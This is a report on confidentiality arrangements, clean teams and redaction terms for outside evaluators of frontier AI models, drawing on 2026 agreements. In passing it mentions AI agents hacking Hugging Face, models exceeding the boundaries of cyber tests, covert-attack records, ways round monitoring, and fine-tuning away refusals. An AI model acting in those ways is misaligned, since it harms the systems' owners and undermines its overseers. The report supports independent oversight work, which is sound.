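# Information barriers and clean teams for outside evaluators of proprietary AI models

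## What outside evaluators see and what developers fear

The companies that build and own the most capable AI models, called developers, increasingly let outside organisations, called evaluators, test those models and audit the safety work behind them. Evaluators can do some of this work with the public product, but the rest requires confidential material, such as a model months before its release, its training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Information barriers, clean teams and a few related arrangements are meant to let evaluators use this material without it reaching a rival or the public.

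OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites validating safety claims and protecting against blind spots as reasons for developers to allow outside testing. But evaluators and rivals often want the same information. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between the two sides, who said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

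### The parties

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the best-known evaluators as small groups, mostly non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work an AI agent can carry out on its own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is a commercial evaluator that Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group.

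Governments have their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

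An evaluator's access depends on the job. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates evaluators who generate new facts, for instance by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from evaluators who analyse evidence that the developer supplies. The first group needs the model, while the second may hardly touch it and still learn more about the company. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or months and use some of its internal resources, can do both jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to adopt this arrangement.

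### From asking questions to opening the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for describing evaluators' access. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines them into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before it.

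| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs and the model's written reasoning; try versions without safety training; switch safety filters off | The standing instructions, the topics in and out of the training data, the safeguards, brief assurances about internal tests |
| AL2, grey-box | See how probable the model finds each piece of text; change how it picks words; fine-tune it (train it further) on the evaluator's own data | Tool and data settings, a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests |
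| AL3, white-box | Read and change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works); fine-tune it towards any objective | What the training data contains and how the developer chose it, full internal reports and transcripts |

The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less. In 2025, Apollo Research and the British institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

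The labels are not fully settled. Hurel and colleagues borrowed them but drew some of the lines differently, putting the model's raw reasoning at AL2 and including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in AL3. Charnock and colleagues stress that an evaluator can use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For anyone worried about theft, the important question is whether the weights leave those servers, and the phrase "AL3 access" in an agreement would leave that open.

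Access under actual arrangements does not increase evenly across the levels either. Six METR employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but Reuters reported that they cannot see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four evaluators access to model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. One of the four, Goodfire, will study the internals of models during training runs. As recently as January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

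Evaluators keep asking for more access because sending prompts is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that answer by multiplying together the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of it, without waiting for the answer to appear.

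Fine-tuning helps show whether a model that declines a question about a pathogen is ignorant or knows the answer and has learned to refuse. Further training on a few examples can remove the refusals, which gives the evaluator a better estimate of what the model could do if misused. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on some behaviour, are harder still for a black-box tester, who has to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues argue that even the full training dataset would not make up for a lack of access to the model's internals when looking for backdoors. Their evidence comes mostly from open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it is still partly a guess how much white-box access would add for the leading closed models.

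People who work for evaluators tend to favour deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, argues that nobody can tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wrote in 2025 that outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and that training data and weights need protection. Both sides accept that access has to fit the purpose of the test, but they differ over who should bear the consequences when access turns out to have been too narrow.

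### How access can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues give the fullest list of the dangers. They ran three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from evaluators and some from developers. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, though the report does not necessarily represent its views.

They identify seven categories of risk. Model theft means that an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which trains an imitation on the original's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means that someone with deep access alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around a model's safeguards without changing the model. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's passwords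 or keys, and access persistence is a login that still works after the evaluation has ended. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary, for example through a careless message or a badly configured folder. They list weaponisation, the use of a model to do harm in the world, separately as a possible outcome.

Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against each of these dangers. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be much harder without it. Reading training data rates high for capability reconstruction, and reading a model's internals rates high for model theft. These are the two kinds of reading that evaluators most want, and both rate just as high for accidental exposure. The power to change the internals rates high for manipulation.

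These are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and few of the incidents behind them involved an evaluator. Their example of capability reconstruction involves an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets. The closest case came in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Attackers do target evaluators, though. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

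Hurel and colleagues mostly set aside another danger, that the model itself may misbehave. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cyber evaluations run by two outside testing partners. Outside testers sometimes use versions with lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities. Rules about who may see what do not cover a model that gets out of its test environment.

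### Three kinds of secret

For the purpose of keeping secrets, it helps to sort confidential material by how it could escape.

The weights of a leading model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so nobody can memorize them, and copying them takes time and network traffic that a developer can watch for. Technical controls are therefore well suited to protecting weights. The developer can keep the files on its own machines, block exports and record every session.

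A training method, a data mixture that worked, or the failure of an expensive approach can be described in one sentence, and logs don't record what people remember. Learning of the failure would spare a rival the experiment. Charnock and colleagues raise this worry about evaluators that serve several companies, whose staff could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to the next. Short facts can also leak when files are tightly guarded. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered the hidden dimension of commercial language models from their outputs alone. The hidden dimension is the length of the internal list of numbers from which a model computes its scores for the next word. However many sets of scores an outsider collects, they vary in only about that many independent directions, so counting the directions gives the length.

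The last kind of information is about the company, such as a release date, an unannounced test score, or the fact that a certain developer has sent a model for testing. People can profit from it without technical skill, and most of it loses its value on the day of the announcement. Until then, it can leak through ordinary behaviour. METR (2026) limits even the developer's identity to the researchers directly involved, and warns its staff that confirming they do *not* have access to something also gives information away.

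A single item can belong to more than one kind. An evaluator can delete the transcript of a test because it is a file, but if the transcript shows a way round the developer's monitoring, anyone who read it also knows a short fact that deletion won't remove. METR (2026) reported that a three-week exercise at Anthropic in 2026 left behind such material, including records of AI agents carrying out covert attacks.

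### One evaluator, two rivals

Outside evaluators commonly test unreleased models for competing developers. METR published pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models within the same month, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored them. Suppose an evaluator is testing unreleased models for two competitors, A and B. One of its researchers learns from A's documents about an unusual training method, and hears over lunch that A plans to release its model in March.

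An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that stops people working on one project from learning what people working on another know. It may consist of separate folders, restricted accounts and a ban on discussing the work in the corridor. METR used one after the exercise at Anthropic. The company got the full 26-page report, while only some METR staff got a copy, and that copy was redacted.

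A clean team is a named group of people who may see the confidential material but must stay out of decisions where it would give someone an unfair advantage. The term comes from company mergers. For example, A might approve four people to read its training records, on condition that none of them advises B on training for a year.

A clean room is an isolated space, physical or digital, where people can examine material but cannot take it away. A could put the records on a computer in its own office and have the four read them there. Brundage and colleagues suggest something close to a combined clean team and clean room, in which the developer shows certain information to part of the audit team, on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

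A screen keeps a person who already knows a secret away from related work. Law firms use screens when they hire a lawyer who once acted for the other side. If a researcher who knows developer A's method later joins the group that tests developer B's models, the evaluator might keep her away from any work on how B trains them. An information barrier instead tries to stop her colleagues from learning the secret in the first place.

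A return-or-destroy undertaking is the evaluator's binding promise to give back or delete A's confidential material when the job ends or whenever A asks. It covers the documents, the transcripts and her notes. It cannot cover her residual knowledge, which is what she remembers about the training method and takes with her to the next project or employer.

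## What evaluators agree to about secrecy and publication

Clean teams, clean rooms and promises to destroy files usually start as clauses in a contract, often a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that the evaluator signs before it sees anything. The contract also determines how much of its findings the evaluator can publish, and most of the open conflict between evaluators and developers in 2026 was about that.

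### Why developers want a contract

A trade secret lasts only while its owner keeps it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's trade secrets directive of 2016 has a nearly identical test. The US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right.

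Suppose developer A lets an evaluator read about its unusual training method without any agreement. One of the evaluator's researchers mentions the method at a conference, and rival B adopts it. A may have no claim against the researcher or B. If the evaluator had signed an NDA, and A had listed who saw the records and kept them on a laptop that never left the building, A could show a court that it took care to protect the method. So A's lawyers have a reason to want paperwork even from an evaluator they trust.

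Trade-secret law also leaves gaps that a contract can close. In the United States, people may lawfully learn a secret by reverse engineering or by working it out themselves. In 2024, researchers recovered the hidden dimension of commercial models from the models' outputs alone, and an evaluator with better access could work out much more. A contract can forbid evaluators from doing this. It can also cover material that might never count as a trade secret, such as an embarrassing test result.

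Legal protection for a developer's secrets does not require the developer to approve an evaluator's conclusions. A right to remove specific secrets from a report before publication would normally count as a reasonable measure to protect them, so a developer that wants to approve the whole text is seeking more than legal protection for its secrets.

### The clauses

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the dangers they identified. They make the developer responsible for every technical control and both sides responsible for every contractual one. They list none for model manipulation, although they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. An evaluator that fine-tunes an unreleased model would want its contract to state which changes it may make and who controls the altered copy. On several other points,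 ordinary commercial NDAs are the nearest precedent.

The definition of confidential material largely determines what the public will learn. A developer's lawyers will usually prefer a definition that covers everything non-public the evaluator receives or derives from its access. That makes the evaluator's own findings confidential, so it needs the developer's consent to publish them. Reuters saw a contract along these lines, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports unless the company agrees. Commercial NDAs normally exclude facts that were already public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient worked out independently. The last exclusion is hard to apply to an evaluation. If a researcher runs her own test on an unreleased model and finds that it deceives users, she produced the result herself, but could do so only because the developer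 gave her the model. Unless the contract covers that case, the two sides will be arguing about it shortly before publication.

A permitted-use clause lets the evaluator use its access only for the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues add non-compete terms for intellectual property and a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging, the mass collection of a model's answers. The ban is hard to write because an honest evaluator also needs many answers to back up its findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for example, drew on about 1,300 transcripts to examine how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A workable clause would have to limit what evaluators do with such logs rather than forbid them to keep any.

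Contracts also limit who may see the material. METR also restricts access internally, sorting information into six levels from public to siloed within the organisation. Hurel and colleagues want developers to assess an evaluator's security before giving access. Some developers also vet individuals. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases gets to approve each member of the outside research teams it now works with. A developer could use that right to keep out a security risk or a critic. If the contract listed the permitted reasons for refusal, it would be easier to tell which had happened.

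Breach-notice clauses oblige an evaluator to report a leak or a stolen password quickly, while the developer can still block further access. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous "dual-use" capability within a number of hours chosen by the parties. That clause serves safety more than secrecy, but the warning goes only to the developer. The evaluator needs a separate right to tell anyone else.

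An evaluator that tries to break a model's safeguards does things that a developer's terms of use normally forbid, so Hurel and colleagues recommend liability waivers or safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research. Liability for leaks is harder to settle. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026), and a leaked training method could cost a developer far more than that. Without a cap on damages, one mistake could put the evaluator out of business, but a low cap would leave the developer largely uncompensated.

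The prospect of losing access is probably the strongest deterrent for an evaluator, and it can discourage criticism as well as carelessness. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Hurel and colleagues want access to end on a fixed date, with a termination procedure and a search for dormant accounts. The duty of secrecy normally continues after that, usually alongside a return-or-destroy clause. Commercial NDAs often last a few years, but many extend the duty for trade secrets for as long as they remain secret, since an owner who lets it lapse may struggle to show reasonable measures to protect them. A duty that ends on release day would be enough for A's release date. For the training method, no fixed number of years is obviously right, because the researcher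 will still remember it when the term ends.

An NDA cannot override a court order, so commercial agreements allow disclosures required by law. They usually require the recipient to warn the owner first, where that is lawful, so that the owner can contest the order.

US law also protects some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, without liability under trade-secret law. The immunity doesn't cover public posts or warnings about dangerous but legal conduct, and much of what worries evaluators is legal. The EU directive is broader and protects people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to serve the general public interest. An American evaluator that wanted to be free to warn the public about a reckless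 but lawful decision would need to negotiate an exception in its contract.

The contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues list include responsible disclosure agreements, which typically give a developer time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. None of the controls covers who decides what an evaluator's report contains, a question that evaluators and developers fought over throughout the autumn of 2026.

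### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and the company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

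Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The banking comparison supports the objection, since bank supervisors have legal powers and METR has only the powers its contract gives it.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had already published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets the minimum independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. In late September President Trump and leading AI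 executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which made independent evaluation one of four safety measures but did not specify how the evaluations should work.

Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the talks also covered limits on where those staff could work. By 8 October the discussions between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently moved on.

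The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

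On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that these redactions cover much the same areas that are off limits to METR's staff, such as customer data.

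SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is harder to place. In September Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. In October it described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If Anthropic's approval rule for new firms applies to Faculty, then Faculty, the evaluator that Anthropic pays directly, also needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

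Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

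The public statements do not settle whether the three broke a reasonable rule. The dispute could still make other employees more cautious, and an embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees. Employees' own confidentiality duties limit what they can tell the evaluator, even if the evaluator's contract is generous.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements in his newsletter, thezvi. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and whether monitoring could detect bad behaviour. OpenAI may withhold information from them if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. It may also ask them to redact confidential information, including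 the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what its researchers learn in conversation. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a safeguard was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

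The rule is sensible, since an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. But when an evaluator asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), when an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A month after the dismissals, most employees would recognize the risk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

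The other three agreements are narrower in different ways. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and, according to thezvi, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

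Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor, but different jobs do need different access. thezvi makes a stronger objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first task listed in Amodei's version of the pledge.

### Who may redact, and who may mention it

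METR has both worked under redactions and reviewed them. In 2025 it read the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) also used an unredacted text to review the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6.

This kind of check depends on the developer making visible redactions, but a developer that writes its own report can omit evidence without redacting anything. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. The section still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey whose results it only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave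 out the underlying material.

When the evaluator writes the report, the developer redacts it, and the evaluator negotiates what it may tell readers about the redactions. Terms have varied widely, even between METR and OpenAI in the same summer. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what METR (2026) called a standard NDA. METR and Redwood Research later gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

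| Evaluation, 2026 | What the developer could control | What the evaluator could tell readers about it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The whole post, which OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve | That OpenAI required approval | METR |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Redaction of sensitive information from a summary | Nothing about the redactions on their own initiative | CNA |
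| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August | Redaction of any non-public information | The broad scope and terms, and whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge | Wijk and colleagues |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Narrowly defined redactions | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content | Reuters |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | thezvi |

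Letting evaluators disclose that something has been withheld reveals very little of the developer's secret information and helps readers a lot. In the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood could state at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report. METR and Redwood paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers can therefore see roughly where that report gives less evidence, but they cannot tell how much OpenAI cut from the monitoring summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

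A developer can influence a report in ways that its formal rights do not cover. OpenAI also commented on the Hugging Face draft, and Wijk and colleagues changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They disclosed in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, but no redaction clause can remove this pressure, because METR could investigate only with OpenAI's consent.

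### METR's November report on Anthropic

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October, with access to figures on training, computing power, internal models and forecasts, and to the employees responsible. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redactions. According to the report's redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk.

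METR could still publish quite a lot. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a more precise METR estimate for benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic even let METR disclose, using codenames, that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

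Readers got less of the explanation behind the numbers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, the shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said it saw no sign of a bottleneck big enough to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information, which is a good reason for readers to want the details too.

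METR disclosed the gaps in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. Much of the missing evidence was also ambiguous. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, and other experts might have read it differently. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

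*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the company did so because the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was describing.

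The argument about a roadmap is serious because evidence about why research is accelerating is hard to separate from instructions for accelerating it. That worry doesn't depend on trade-secret law. But the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and it gets stronger as the evidence gets more alarming. If developers applied it consistently, the public would see the least evidence when it most needed to check. A few more outsiders could read the evidence under the same duty of secrecy as METR, without the developer publishing it to everyone.

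Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information. White gave the same two reasons as McCandlish and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She did not offer a private reading.

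Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that number was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. People who had only the public report could not have noticed the difference in confidence.

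### Which duties come from law

Most of an evaluator's obligations to a developer come from their contract. The clearest statutory duty of secrecy in this field is in Article 78 of the EU AI Act. It obliges the European Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain through their work, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and Article 78 would bind them.

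It is less clear whether the article covers an evaluator invited by a developer. It reads more naturally as a rule for public authorities and the people who work for them, although one could argue that testing a model to help its developer comply with the Act counts as involvement in applying it. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the article in place of an NDA.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators some protection in return. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. They also agree to give some outside evaluators access after release, and not to take legal action against those who follow the rules for testing and disclosure. Under those rules, a developer cannot delay publication for more than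 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. In October, METR had asked developers for "timely" publication of its assessments but did not specify a number of days.

In Illinois, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Compulsory audits remove one source of the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described, because a developer that dislikes one audit cannot skip the next. The requirement alone does not determine how much of each audit the public can read.

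## Clean teams: who may see the material and what they may do next

A contract can bind everyone at an evaluator, but a secret is safer if only a few of them learn it. Lawyers developed clean teams for mergers between competitors. The teams work well there partly because of conditions that AI evaluation lacks.

### How clean teams work in mergers

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs to know about the competitor's costs, customers and prices. But the two companies are still rivals until the deal closes, and sharing such details can break US competition law. In March 2018, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law alongside the Justice Department, published guidance called *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence*.

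While reviewing a merger in the hair transplant business, the FTC found that the two chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. It did not challenge the merger, but it brought a case over the exchange. In another case, two makers of aluminium tubes shared current and future pricing plans for individual customers, and the FTC challenged both the merger and the exchange. It warned that the exchange could have done more harm, for longer, if the deal had fallen through, because the companies would have gone on competing.

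Suppose one tube maker wants to buy another. The buyer's outside lawyers vet everyone on the clean team, including anyone who joins later. FTC staff want the team to exclude anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. The law firm K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) also rules out people involved in sales or in selecting customers. A finance analyst could therefore join, but the sales director could not. Outside consultants often do part of the work because they don't sell tubes themselves.

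The members sign an agreement about how to handle the data and whom they may discuss it with, normally one another and the consultants. They read the data in a data room that blocks downloads and emails. They then write a report for the buyer's executives that gives combined figures without naming customers, for example that the seller's ten largest customers pay 4 per cent below list price on average. Lawyers check the report before anyone outside the team reads it, and Jones Day (2018), another law firm, advises them to redact it where necessary.

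FTC staff do not prescribe a waiting period, but clean team agreements commonly bar members from pricing or sales jobs for a set time, often six months to a year, if the deal fails. If the deal succeeds, the restriction no longer matters because the companies have merged. FTC staff also expect the lawyers to enforce the rules. Lawyers who find an improper exchange should stop it, work out whether and how anyone used the information, and preferably tell the FTC before its staff find the documents.

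### Choosing the members of an evaluation team

An evaluator does not sell a rival model, so it resembles the consultants more than the buyer. The reason for secrecy is different too. The law stops merging companies from swapping prices, even if they are willing, to protect competition. In an evaluation, the developer wants to keep its own secrets and can negotiate rules that protect them. Competition law could still matter if an evaluator shared prices or release dates among several developers, because they could then coordinate.

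Unlike merging companies, developers A and B will still be rivals when the evaluation ends, so the evaluator's staff are always in the position of a clean team whose deal has fallen through.

In AI evaluations, the developer that owns the secrets often vets the outside team, whereas in a merger the side that receives the data vets its own. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could interpret "conflicts of interest" broadly enough to exclude a critic. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

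The law may exclude even people whom all parties trust. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information, which is a difficulty for evaluators that recruit internationally.

Some evaluators sell products. Apollo, for example, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo's team access to OpenAI's monitoring systems. By analogy with the merger rule that excludes pricing staff, the people who build Watcher should stay off that team.

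A small team can also have more material than it can read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A membership list that names only people does not specify which AI models may read the material. This matters in practice because METR uses models from several developers in its research and engineering. If a researcher pasted A's internal transcripts into an assistant run by B, the transcripts would be on B's servers.

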